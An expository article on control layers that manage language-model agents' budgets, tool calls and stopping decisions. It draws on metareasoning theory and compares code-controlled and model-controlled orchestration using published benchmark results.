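# Control layers that decide when language-model agents call a model, search or stop

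## What a control layer decides

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results until a task ends. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and research assistants that search the web before they answer. Every step costs money because providers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. A search or database query adds its own charge and delay.

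A control layer is the code between the agent and its models and tools. Before each step, it chooses, permits or refuses the next action, or ends the run (one attempt at one task, from first step to stop). It works within a budget, which limits the money, tokens, time or other resources a run may use, and under rules, which are conditions on actions other than limits on resource use.

Running agents without a control layer can be expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which an engineering team deployed four cooperating research agents. Two of them got stuck in a loop of clarification requests that nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The system had no stop conditions, budget limits or live cost monitoring.

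### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, meaning an action by something outside the model, such as a shell, a search engine or a database. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

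Codex resends the whole record with each call, so later steps tend to cost more than early ones. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth call sends 10,000 tokens, and the ten calls together send 55,000. Providers reduce this cost by caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. Bolin notes that changing the model mid-conversation forfeits the cache, so even switching to a cheaper model adds the cost of reprocessing the conversation.

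Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, describes a short session in which the user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model requests a run of the test suite, and the program runs it and returns three failures. In the second, the model reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. It then writes a closing message, and the run ends. A cap of two turns would have stopped the run after the diagnosis but before the edit.

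The model in this session produces only text, so its request to edit a file changes nothing until the program carries it out. A control layer acts between the request and its execution. Anthropic's kit lets developers attach their own code at fixed points in the loop to approve, alter or block a request before it takes effect. When the code blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Blocking a call therefore also uses computation, because the model has to read the rejection and respond.

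### The decisions

Before the program sends a prompt, the control layer can decide whether the step needs a model and, if so, which one. Rerunning a test suite after an edit needs no model, because ordinary code can do it every time. Listing the files in a folder may need only a small model.

When the model outputs a search request, the layer can decide whether the search is worth running. It may not be if, for example, the record already contains the answer or the last three searches returned the same pages.

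For any other action, the layer decides whether the rules allow it, and price does not affect that decision. In Ye and Tan's example, an agent with a contract for data analysis is not allowed to call a payment service, even if the connection is technically open to it.

Finally, the layer decides whether to stop. Without a control layer, the model alone decides this, by returning a message with no tool call. Anthropic's kit has no default limit on turns or spending, though the developer can set one for each. A control layer can end the run sooner. It can also check the result when the model tries to finish, and make the model continue if the check fails.

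### Three places for control

Developers can put control into the model itself, through instructions or training. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives the model a token budget for the whole loop and a running countdown, so that it can prioritize and finish cleanly. The budget is a soft limit that nothing enforces. OpenRouter, a gateway that offers the same feature, describes the budget on its *TaskBudget* reference page as advisory, not a hard cap. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) instead trains a model to weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the computation it requires.

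Ye and Tan review earlier work in which stating a token budget in the prompt cut token use by 68 percent and accuracy by less than 5 percent. The same work found that models often exceed the budget when it is tight. Builders can therefore use such prompts to save many tokens on average, but the prompts are least reliable when the budget is tight, which is when a limit matters most.

Code around the loop can enforce limits that a model might ignore if they were only in its instructions. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, ends a run when it reaches a limit on turns, total tokens or output tokens, or when an outside program cancels it. Such limits cover only the work that the code applying them controls. Docker, for example, caps spending across a whole session, including work that one agent delegates to another. But it keeps its counters in memory, so they reset after a restart,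 and they don't include work done by external programs.

Control-layer code may itself call a model. The *LLMController* in Council, another agent framework, uses a language model to plan execution from the context, the available sequences of steps and the budget. Ordinary code still makes the final decision about what runs, which is what matters for enforcement.

The remaining place for a control layer is either a gateway, which relays requests from many programs to model providers, or the provider's own servers. Ye and Tan report that platforms at this level already track budgets, send alerts and limit the rate of requests for a whole organisation. A gateway is a good backstop because it can refuse a request even when the agent's own code has no check in it. But it handles requests without the context of the task, so it can't easily tell a tenth useless attempt from the last step before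 a correct answer. Commands that the agent runs on a local machine never pass through it. Code around the loop has the record of the run and can refuse an action before it happens, so most of the step-by-step decisions belong there.

### The problem stated formally

Let π be the rule by which the control layer picks each step, given the record so far and the budget that remains. Let V be the value of the final result, C_i the total amount of resource i that the run consumes, and B_i the budget for that resource. The layer's problem is then:

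$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[V] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i \le B_i \ \text{ for every resource } i$$

Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, state a version of this for agents that answer questions by combining several facts. Their V scores agreement with a reference answer from 0 to 1. They limit two resources, tool calls and output tokens, and at each step the controller chooses whether to search, split the question into parts or answer. Ye and Tan allow any number of resources. Their sample budgets include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds and five dollars. The run ends when any one budget is exhausted.

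The expectation in the formula applies to the value but not to the costs, so the result has to be good on average, while the budget has to hold in every run. For example, an agent that spends $1 in 99 out of 100 runs and $50 in the other averages about $1.49 per run but still breaks a $5 limit.

The problem is hard because the controller must choose each step before it has all the relevant information. In Fang and colleagues' setup, the agent has the question, the record and the remaining budgets before a step, but it doesn't know what evidence a search will return, how good the final answer will be or exactly how many tokens the next step will generate. Their controller therefore chooses based on the step's estimated budget use and deducts the actual use afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the run can exceed its limit before it stops, by an amount called the overshoot.

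### The value of a computation

The same problem is much older than language models. A chess or Othello program has to decide which positions to examine and when to stop and move. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the central idea, choosing computations by how much they can be expected to improve the decision, to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who arrived at it independently in 1968. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned it into a working program by treating each search step, like each move on the board, as a decision.

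Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's later book, gives the definition compactly. Write α for the action the agent would take now, α_S for the action it would take after a further computation S, and U for the worth of an action. The value of the computation is the improvement minus the cost of the time it takes:

$$\text{value}(S) = \big[\,U(\alpha_S) - U(\alpha)\,\big] - \text{cost}(S)$$

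Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so the program uses their expected values. Under the definition, it keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive expected net value, and then acts on the best option it has.

A computation has no benefit unless it can change the action. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper that he first presented in 1990, makes this exact for games. Suppose the best known move has value α, and further search would give a rival move some new value x with probability density p(x). The expected benefit of that search is

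$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty} (x-\alpha)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The integral starts at α, so it counts only the outcomes in which the rival overtakes the favourite. Russell tested the method at Othello against a standard search that looked six moves ahead and scored positions the same way. His program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for the standard search. Eight games are too few to rank the two programs, but they are enough to show that his could play competitively while examining about a sixtieth as many positions.

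A control layer can price an agent's search in the same way. Suppose the agent has an answer with a 0.70 chance of being correct, and one more search, which costs 3 cents, would raise the chance to 0.75. If a correct answer is worth v and a wrong one nothing, the search adds 0.05v in expected value, so it is worth running when v is more than 60 cents. If a correct answer is worth $1, the search adds 5 cents and the layer should run it, but if a correct answer is worth 40 cents, the search adds only 2 cents and the layer should refuse it.

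The extra 0.05 could come entirely from searches that change the agent's answer. Suppose there are two candidate answers and the agent favours the first. Nine times in ten, the search supports the first answer and raises its chance of being correct to 0.75. One time in ten, the search contradicts it and lowers its chance to 0.25, so the agent switches to the other answer, which now has a 0.75 chance. Switching adds 0.50 to the chance of being correct in that one case out of ten, an average gain of 0.05. An agent that kept its first answer whatever the search returned would still be correct 70 percent of the time, but would have spent 3 cents on the search.

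Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, with a correct answer worth $1, certainty would be worth 30 cents, so the best policy runs at most ten searches on average. A single run can go on for longer. They describe a case in which results for and against keep cancelling out, so one more sample is always worth its cost. A builder who needs a predictable bill must therefore also set a cap, which will sometimes prevent a search that was worth running.

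The calculation above looks only one step ahead, an assumption that Russell and Wefald themselves showed does not hold in general. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director. The first search finds only the director's name and leaves the chance of a correct answer at 0.70, while a second search, using the name, raises it to 0.90. If a correct answer is worth $1, the first search alone loses 3 cents, but the two searches together cost 6 cents and add 20 cents of expected value. A layer that looks one step ahead would never start searching. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step test favours continuing, so does the best policy. If the estimates are right, a positive result is therefore a sound reason to continue, but a negative one is a much weaker reason to stop. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a step more fully, as the improvement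 from taking it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

Under a hard budget, a step's price also understates its full cost, because money spent now can't pay for a better step later. An agent with 5 cents left that runs a 3-cent search can't afford another one, even if the second would be more useful. Fang and colleagues account for this by penalizing further searches when the budget is tight.

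Working out the value of a step also takes computation, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* warns that choosing what to compute can require an extremely large amount of it. In the example, the search was worth 2 cents net at a value of $1, so spending 2 cents on a model call to find that out would cancel the gain. This is a strong argument for using cheap tests in code, even crude ones, when the steps are cheap.

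The theory fits agents less well because some of their steps do more than compute. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies the theory's comparison of benefits and drawbacks to reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking results, but notes that a tool may act on the interface as well as return information. A game program that examines a bad move loses only time, whereas an agent that runs the wrong shell command may delete the user's files. A designer could in principle subtract that loss from the value of the step, but would have to estimate the risk of a rare event, which isn't necessary with a rule that forbids the command.

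### Contract and anytime algorithms

Research on computing under time limits distinguishes anytime algorithms from contract algorithms. An anytime algorithm always has some answer ready and improves it as it runs, so an outside program can interrupt it at any point. A contract algorithm receives its time budget before it starts and plans to finish within it, so it may have nothing useful to return if interrupted early.

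In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, Zilberstein and colleagues work out how best to build an interruptible algorithm by running contract algorithms in sequence. A simple version doubles the time budget with each run, from one second to two, four and then eight. If it is interrupted just before the fifteenth second, the eight-second run is unfinished, and the system returns the answer from the four-second run. To be interruptible, the system has used about three quarters of the time on runs that contributed nothing to that answer.

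An agent under a plain spending cap may be unable to plan for the limit and may have no answer to return when it gets there. When a cap ends a run in Anthropic's kit, the program receives the cost and an identifier for resuming the session, but no final text. One remedy is to give the model its budget at the start, as the token countdown does, so that it can plan to finish in time. Ye and Tan take this view and describe an agent with a fixed budget as a contract algorithm. The model may still overspend, so the hard limit has to stay in place. The other remedy is to have the agent save its best answer so far after every few steps, which uses extra tokens in every run but leaves something to return if the run is cut off.

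## Choosing how much of the path to fix in code

Before building a control layer, a designer must decide how much of each run's path to fix in code. In a code-controlled run, code sets the order of the steps and calls a model only for particular tasks. In a model-controlled run, such as the Codex loop or Anthropic's test-fixing session, the model decides what to do next at each step. Many systems combine the two.

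### From a fixed sequence to a free run

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, give the example of fetching eight web pages, summarizing each and producing a report. A three-line loop in code can fetch each page and call a model to summarize it. If the model runs the loop instead, it decides at every turn whether to fetch, summarize or write, and it may fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or stop early.

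A graph is between these extremes. The builder specifies the steps and the permitted moves between them, and leaves some choices to the model. For example, after each summary the model could choose between the next page on the list and a page that the last one linked to, while code blocks the report step until all eight summaries exist. The graph can also grow during the run. In Qi, Zhang and colleagues' own design, a model's judgment can trigger further functions, but each function is ordinary code, and the model cannot change the limits on its loops.

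| | Fixed sequence | Graph with some model choices | Model-controlled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Known before the run | One of the paths in the graph | Known only afterwards |
| Cost | Number of calls nearly constant | Depends on the path | Varies from run to run |
| Worst case | All stages with all retries | The costliest path, if every loop has a cap | Whatever the tools, rules and hard limit allow |
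| Audit trail | The same named stages every time | The path taken and the model's choice at each branch | A complete record, but with a different shape each time |

If the code fixes the sequence of steps, the builder can calculate the maximum cost in advance. Eight summaries and a report take nine model calls, or at most 27 if the code retries each call up to twice. Capping the length of each call then sets a maximum price. When a model controls the run, the only such maximum is the run's hard limit. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on automating IT operations, estimates that a workflow without a model uses no tokens, fixed steps with a few model calls use roughly 1,000 to 5,000, and agents that reason between checkpoints use roughly 10,000 to 50,000.

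Code that sets the order of steps doesn't control what the model writes at each step. The model may summarize the same page differently each time, and the code will put a wrong summary into the report just as it would a correct one.

### A test that varied only the control

Most comparisons of the two approaches change several things at once. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, changed only whether code or a language model controlled the steps. The task was to translate 382 programs into Python from COBOL, an old language still common in finance and government. The programs came from a standard test suite and averaged about 1,200 lines, and most had tests with known results.

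Both versions used the same three models, six tools, prompts and settings. In the code-controlled version, a program applied, validated and tested the model's translation in a fixed order, with a limited number of retries. In the model-controlled version, the model chose which tools to use, in what order, what repairs to make and when to stop. Lwin and Kumar repeated each translation with different random seeds to see how much the results varied.

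The paper defines accuracy as the share of a program's tests on which the Python output matches the COBOL output. A run succeeds only if the translation executes without errors and passes every test. Two more measures describe the worst runs. If one program has 100 runs, the 5th percentile is roughly the accuracy of the fifth-worst run, and what the paper calls conditional value at risk is the mean accuracy of the ten worst. This mean falls if the very worst run gets worse, whereas the 5th percentile may not change.

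| Model | Control | Mean accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

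With all three models, code control was slightly more accurate and did slightly better in its bad runs, by at most 0.010. Model control had a higher success rate with all three, by 0.016 to 0.034. The abstract mentions accuracy, bad runs and cost but omits the success rate, where the difference in quality was largest. The table gives no margins of error, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

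The two results are compatible because a successful run has an accuracy of 1, so all the lost accuracy comes from failed runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, model control failed less often, but the averages imply that its failed runs passed about 56 percent of their tests, compared with about 65 percent under code control. The success rate matters more if the tests catch every failure and nobody uses a failed translation, but the severity of the failures also matters if partly wrong programs can go into use unnoticed.

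The difference in cost was much larger. On the complex groups of programs, model control often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, compared with about 400,000 to 700,000 for code control. In the most expensive category, programs that read and write sequential files, a successful translation cost over $140 under model control and about $40 under code control. Lwin and Kumar caution that translation has well-defined stages and automatic tests, which may favour code control more than exploratory programming would.

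### Procedures written by experts

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, report a much larger gain in quality. In their system, built at Alibaba, an expert writes the whole procedure as code that calls a model only within particular steps. They tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip requests with budgets and other conditions. With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.56 percent of its plans met every condition, compared with 18.00 percent for the cooperating agents in *ATLAS* (2025).

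The two figures probably come from different sets of queries. Qiu and colleagues describe a test on 1,000 queries with three random seeds, but no whole number of plans out of 3,000 rounds to 35.56 percent. A result of 64 out of 180 does, and the benchmark's separate validation set has 180 queries. *ATLAS* reports 23.33 percent on that set with the same model, which is probably the fairer comparison.

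The expert's code also already contained checks that the benchmark's scorer applies, such as never repeating a restaurant, while the agents in *ATLAS* had to discover the conditions themselves. These commonsense conditions account for the code-controlled system's whole advantage in the validation results. It met all of them in 54.44 percent of its plans, compared with 37.78 percent for *ATLAS*. Both systems scored 38.89 percent on the conditions that travellers stated explicitly.

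Qiu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by putting the same rules into the rival systems' prompts. On 100 tasks, their system scored 37.20 and the best rival scored 24.50. They define this score as the average of two rates of satisfied conditions, but that average would be about 71 for their system's main results, so it is unclear what the 37.20 measures.

The main difference between *ATLAS* and the expert's code is whether a model or code checks the plan. *ATLAS* also runs its agents in a set pattern, with caps on checks and searches, so the comparison doesn't test code control against model control. A plain agent that chose every step itself scored 11.67 percent on the validation set, much lower than either structured system. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the expert's code may have no lead over *ATLAS*. The expert's code scored 40.00 percent, while *ATLAS* scored 35.00 percent on the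 test queries and 44.44 percent on the validation set.

The stronger argument for the design comes from its use at the company. One workflow diagnoses servers that run out of memory. It involves saving a copy of the memory, which freezes the program for a while. The code blocks this step until the server has stopped receiving users' requests. Live servers froze this way about six times a quarter before the check was added, and never afterwards. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but the mechanism leaves little doubt that the check was the cause.

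Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, fix the path for a different kind of expert work, assigning traded goods the codes that determine import duty. Their workflow has six stages:

1. A model extracts the product's material, form and use.
2. A search retrieves about forty candidate headings from the tariff.
3. A model cuts these to about ten, using only the text of the headings.
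4. A model ranks the ten against the tariff's legal notes and keeps three.
5. A model chooses a six-digit subheading.
6. A model ranks the final candidates and quotes the notes that support or exclude each one.

The tariff itself has this hierarchy, so the model doesn't need to plan. The workflow chose the benchmark's four-digit heading for 75.0 percent of 632 products and its six-digit code for 64.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a model-controlled agent on the same model, so these figures are little evidence of whether the fixed order improved accuracy.

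They do show how useful the audit trail is. The team traced all 158 wrong headings to a stage. In 102 cases the right heading reached the fourth stage, which kept it but didn't rank it first, so that is the stage to improve. An expert, working from another model's assessments, also reviewed 226 cases where the workflow and the benchmark disagreed on the six-digit code. The tariff's rules supported the workflow's code in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34, while 83 were arguable and 13 had faulty data. In one case the benchmark had put a self-adhesive phone film in a leftover category for plastic articles, although another heading specifically names self-adhesive plastic film.

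### Whether control errors compound

Qi, Zhang and colleagues make a more general argument against model control. A model samples each of its decisions from a probability distribution, so every choice of a next step has some chance of being wrong. If each is right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the run, the chance that a run of n steps succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

If each step independently succeeds with probability p = 0.99, the probability that all 50 steps succeed is about 0.61. A better model with p = 0.999 would raise it to 0.95, but a long enough task would lower it again. They argue that only a loop written in code guarantees that something happens exactly n times.

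The formula assumes that errors are independent and cannot be repaired. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested the prediction by joining tasks into chains of up to twenty. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the tasks one at a time, which predicts about 35 percent for a chain of twenty, but it passed 72.7 percent of the chains. Part of the gap is an artifact of the grading, which ignores earlier mistakes if nothing later depends on them. The paper's other explanation is that success is correlated, meaning that a model that can handle the early tasks in an environment can usually handle the later ones too.

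*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much repair can matter. In its simple model, a run is clean, contains an error or has failed. With the paper's illustrative values, an error enters a clean run with a probability of 0.03 per step, and a run that contains an error fails with a probability of 0.05 per step. If the agent never repairs anything, about 43 percent of runs get through 50 steps without failing, and half of those are clean. If errors enter at the same rate but the agent repairs an existing error with a probability of 0.5 per step, about 88 percent get through, and nearly all of those are clean.

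Agents are better at repairing errors when something alerts them to the problem. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as the game rejecting a building site. When no error message appeared, they lost track of details and skipped late steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise finds that agents rarely recover on their own from a mistake they can't see, but can recover when given an outside signal.

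If a page fails to load in the eight-page task, the agent gets an error and will probably try again, but it gets no error if it forgets the fifth page. The compounding argument is therefore strongest for silent omissions. Code can also catch these without fixing the whole order, by counting the summaries when the model tries to finish and returning a message that the fifth is missing.

Errors also accumulate in fixed sequences, which often can't return to an earlier stage to correct them. In 35 of the tariff workflow's 158 errors, the second-stage search missed the right heading. No later stage could search again, so even good reasoning afterwards could not correct those runs. A model-controlled agent might have noticed that none of the candidates fitted and tried other search terms.

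Qi, Zhang and colleagues also tested their own design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. Their code-controlled agent scored 86.8 percent in at most 15 steps, while the public leaderboard lists 72.1 percent for the same model with up to 100 steps. The result shows that the design works, but not how much of the gain comes from code control, because their agent covered only three kinds of task and the surrounding software also differed in other ways.

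### Open-ended work and stronger models

Developers can't write the steps in advance when each step depends on what the previous one finds. Qi, Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that model control may suit exploratory research. Fixed procedures also need upkeep. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on software development inside large organizations, describes them as laborious to write, limited to one task and easily broken by changes to the systems they use.

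*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), for example, compared a workflow designed for reproducing findings to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same model for both. The workflow was more cautious and stayed closer to the evidence, but it had no clear advantage in reproducing the findings. It did worse when the task called for improvised fixes, which better suited Claude Code's looser loop.

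The most direct 2026 evidence on strong models comes from machine learning engineering. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours on one graphics processor to compete in past public data-science contests. They first fixed the search in code, which started a fresh session for each attempt and used one of four strategies to choose which earlier attempt to build on, such as always using the latest or always using the best. None of the four did significantly better than the others. They then let one agent direct a single long session, and it won more medals than agents did under any of the four strategies.

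That agent also did well against published systems with more elaborate control. Using GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, it won medals in 62.5 percent of the contests, compared with 47.1 percent for the best rival on the same model, hardware and time limit. No rival significantly beat it on any frontier model. A more structured system came out ahead on average only with the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the margins of error overlapped.

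Its model use cost an estimated $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for one rival, because a single long session keeps resending a growing record. The difference hardly matters here, since a day on the processor costs between $24 and $85, but it would matter a great deal in a customer-service system whose only large expense is model calls. The agent was also still subject to outside code, which enforced the 24 hours.

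*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Supporting code written by strong models greatly improved weaker models' results, but the gains shrank as the supported model got stronger, and the code could then break things the model already did correctly. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), however, found more benefit at higher reasoning effort when it prescribed a sequence of research, planning, implementation and verification to GPT-5.4 on 80 terminal tasks. At low effort, the model solved no more tasks with the sequence and cost 56 percent more. At high effort, it solved five tasks it had failed without the sequence, failed two it had solved, and cost 7 percent less. The task counts are small, but they don't support a rule that structure only helps weaker reasoning.

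Code control has a large advantage on repeated procedures, even with recent models. In *Agent Behavior as Code*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a program for a kind of task, which ordinary code then ran. They compared this with an agent controlled by the same model. On a simulated telecom help desk, the programs solved 71.9 percent of tasks and the agent solved 47.4 percent, where a task counted as solved only if all four attempts succeeded. Once written, the programs cost about a thirteenth as much to run as the agent.

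On office web tasks that occurred only once, the same approach solved 62.4 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the agent, though this gap narrowly missed the paper's strict threshold for significance. It also cost about 2.4 times as much as the agent, because its design required the model to write a program that would be used only once.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Code that compensates for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tends to become unnecessary as models improve. Code that organizes the work or limits what each agent has to keep track of doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength, and neither do prices or safety requirements. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that the minimum amount of control depends partly on such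 requirements. Builders can therefore expect to remove code that tells a strong model how to solve a problem, but keep code that limits its spending or prevents dangerous actions.

### Matching the control to the task

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises builders to start with a fixed workflow and move to an agent only when the task needs open-ended exploration or the choice of steps depends on the situation. This is sound advice if someone can already write down the steps, as with tariff codes or a server team's manual. If nobody can, a model will have to control the first version, and builders can check its records to see whether the runs follow a common path.

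Repetition matters because a fixed procedure has an upfront cost. Let A be the cost of writing it, c_m the cost of a model-controlled run and c_p the cost of a run of the procedure. The procedure pays for itself when the number of runs n satisfies

$$n > \frac{A}{c_m - c_p}$$

If an engineer spends $600 on a workflow that saves $3 a run, it breaks even at 200 runs. If changes elsewhere force a rewrite every month, it needs 200 runs a month to break even. Workflows can be cheap to write, as Qiu and colleagues' examples are only 87 to 332 lines of code. In the telecom test, a model wrote the program, and the savings covered its cost after about 1.4 passes through the benchmark.

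The formula assumes that the fixed procedure is cheaper to run, but it isn't always. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared a simple agent loop with a scripted workflow of several agents, using the same model and files. The loop cost about 40 percent as much for the same result. Each was run only once, and the loop had more ways to stop, but the comparison shows that a script with many model calls can cost more than an agent that calls the model only when necessary.

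The harm from a wrong step can outweigh all of this. If a step in the wrong order could take down a server or send money, code should set at least that part of the order, even in a task that happens once. The same is true if an auditor needs to see that every case went through the same checks. Letting the model choose the order is easier to justify where mistakes do little harm and tests reveal them, as in most programming, because the agent can then correct them.

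### Hybrid designs

Most tasks need more than one kind of control. The debris-flow simulation software described in *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) always runs its programs in the same order, each using the output of the one before. Its designers fixed that order in code and used model-driven agents only where judgment is needed. A builder can divide most workflows this way by asking, for each step, whether the choice of the next step depends on something that only a model can interpret.

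The reverse arrangement also works, where the model chooses what to do but some of its tools are short fixed procedures. For example, a single tool for handling a return can check the stock, look up the price and apply the discount in order, so the model doesn't have to make a separate call for each step. Qiu and colleagues cut the number of tool calls in a retail system from 11 to 2 this way. The agent can still choose which procedures to run, but it can't skip a step inside one.

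Another option is escalation, or handing work to something more capable, in which a model-controlled agent runs only when the fixed sequence fails. For the most expensive COBOL programs, a fixed attempt at about $40, followed by a $140 agent run for one program in ten, would average roughly $54 per program. The agent might succeed less often than usual, since it would get only the hard programs. This approach also needs a reliable test for failure. A layer can also learn from past runs which of several workflows to try first, which is similar to choosing a model.

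A system can also move from model control to code control as it gains experience. *Progressive Crystallization* describes letting agents solve new problems, then turning the steps of proven runs into workflows that need no model. A flawed workflow would repeat its mistake on every later case. Qi, Lyu and colleagues guard against this by testing each new program on altered versions of its task before storing it. When they removed the test, some programs wrote wrong values into the records, and one did not use its input at all.

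## Building a layer that different agents can use

A company might run a coding assistant, a research agent and a help-desk agent, each with different limits and rules. The same code can add up spending and refuse steps for all of them. To make this code reusable, a builder attaches it at the same points in every agent's loop, has it keep its own record of each run, and stores the limits and rules in settings outside the agent's code.

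### Hook points

A hook point is a place in the loop where the framework runs the builder's code before it continues. Five hook points cover most of what a control layer does. A turn here means one pass through the loop, with one model call and any tool calls the model requests.

| Hook point | What the layer can do there |
|---|---|
| Before a model call | Refuse the call, choose another model or supply a response itself |
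| After a model call | Charge for the tokens and read what the model wants to do next |
| Before a tool call | Allow, refuse or change the action |
| After a tool call | Charge for the tool and edit the result before the model reads it |
| End of a turn | End the run or make the agent continue |

A layer needs to run code both before and after a call. It has to run code before the call to prevent a payment, and after a model call to get the number of tokens used, which the provider reports only with the response. Pydantic AI is one of the frameworks that allow both. Code that runs before a model call there can skip the call and supply a response, so a layer could answer a repeated question from a cache without paying for it again.

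Frameworks use different names and data formats for these points, so a layer that serves several frameworks needs a short adapter for each. The adapter turns the framework's event into a common description of the step, which lists the agent, the proposed action, its inputs and the run. The rest of the layer can then stay the same when a team changes framework.

Calls that bypass the hooks also bypass the layer. *Resource-Constrained Agentic Planning Loop*, a small demonstration agent with a limit of ten model calls and $0.20 per task, prevents this by wrapping the budget check around the only function that contacts the model. The check therefore applies to every model call, including calls from code added later.

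### The record and the settings

The layer needs its own record because frameworks edit the agent's conversation during a run. LangChain's *Custom middleware*, a guide to adding code at hook points, includes a sample that ends a run when the conversation reaches 50 messages. LangChain also offers a component that summarizes old messages and, by default, keeps only the latest 20. If a builder sets it to act at 40 messages, each summary lowers the count, so the run may never reach 50. A separate counter that only goes up avoids this problem.

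Ye and Tan suggest a single number for how close a run is to its limits. Write t for the time since the run started, τ for its time limit, c_i(t) for the amount of resource i it has used so far and B_i for the budget for that resource. The number is then

$$u(t) = \max\left(\frac{t}{\tau},\ \max_i \frac{c_i(t)}{B_i}\right)$$

A run that has used 40,000 of 100,000 tokens, 45 of 50 tool calls and two of ten minutes has a budget use of 0.9, because tool calls are the resource closest to its limit. The layer can give this number to any agent, whatever resources the agent's budget covers.

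The record should also include how each run ended. Ye and Tan use four outcomes: fulfilled, violated (the run reached a resource limit), expired (it ran out of time) and terminated (someone cancelled it). Their definitions can overlap. A run that completes its task with its last permitted token meets the conditions for both fulfilled and violated, so the layer should test for success first. Otherwise, some successful runs will count as failures when the team reviews its limits.

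Settings can be very simple. The demonstration agent reads its budget, model name and token price from one file at startup, so changing a limit doesn't require changing the code. LangChain's model-call limit takes its numbers as arguments, so the same component can give a help-desk agent five calls per run and a coding agent fifty. Ye and Tan put all of a task's limits into one specification: the agent's inputs and required outputs, the tools it may use, its resources and time, and the conditions for success and for stopping. A team could then replace the agent and keep the specification.

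### The decision procedure

The layer runs the same procedure for every step the agent proposes:

```text
control(step):
    if the rules forbid step:
        result = refusal and reason
    else if estimated_cost(step) > remaining:
        if step has a cheaper substitute:
            return control(substitute)
        result = refusal and reason
    else if estimated_benefit(step) <= estimated_cost(step):
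        result = refusal and reason
    else:
        result = execute(step)

    remaining = remaining - actual_cost(step)
    add the step, decision and cost to the record
    if should_stop(record, remaining):
        end the run
    return result to the agent
```

The layer checks the rules first because it should block a forbidden action however beneficial the action seems. If it combined everything into one score, it could allow a forbidden refund to an angry customer because the estimated benefit was high. It checks the budget before estimating benefit because the budget check only compares two numbers, while the estimate may need its own model call. That call would be wasted if the step didn't fit the budget.

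If the layer substitutes a cheaper step, it must run that step through all the checks from the beginning, because it can break a rule that the original step didn't. For example, the cheaper model might belong to a provider that isn't allowed to receive customer data.

The layer subtracts the actual cost from the balance before checking whether to stop, since otherwise the check uses an old balance and may allow one step too many. Another sample from LangChain has a similar mistake. It adds one to a counter after each model call and, before the next call, ends the run if the counter is above 10. The counter is exactly 10 before the eleventh call, so that call goes ahead.

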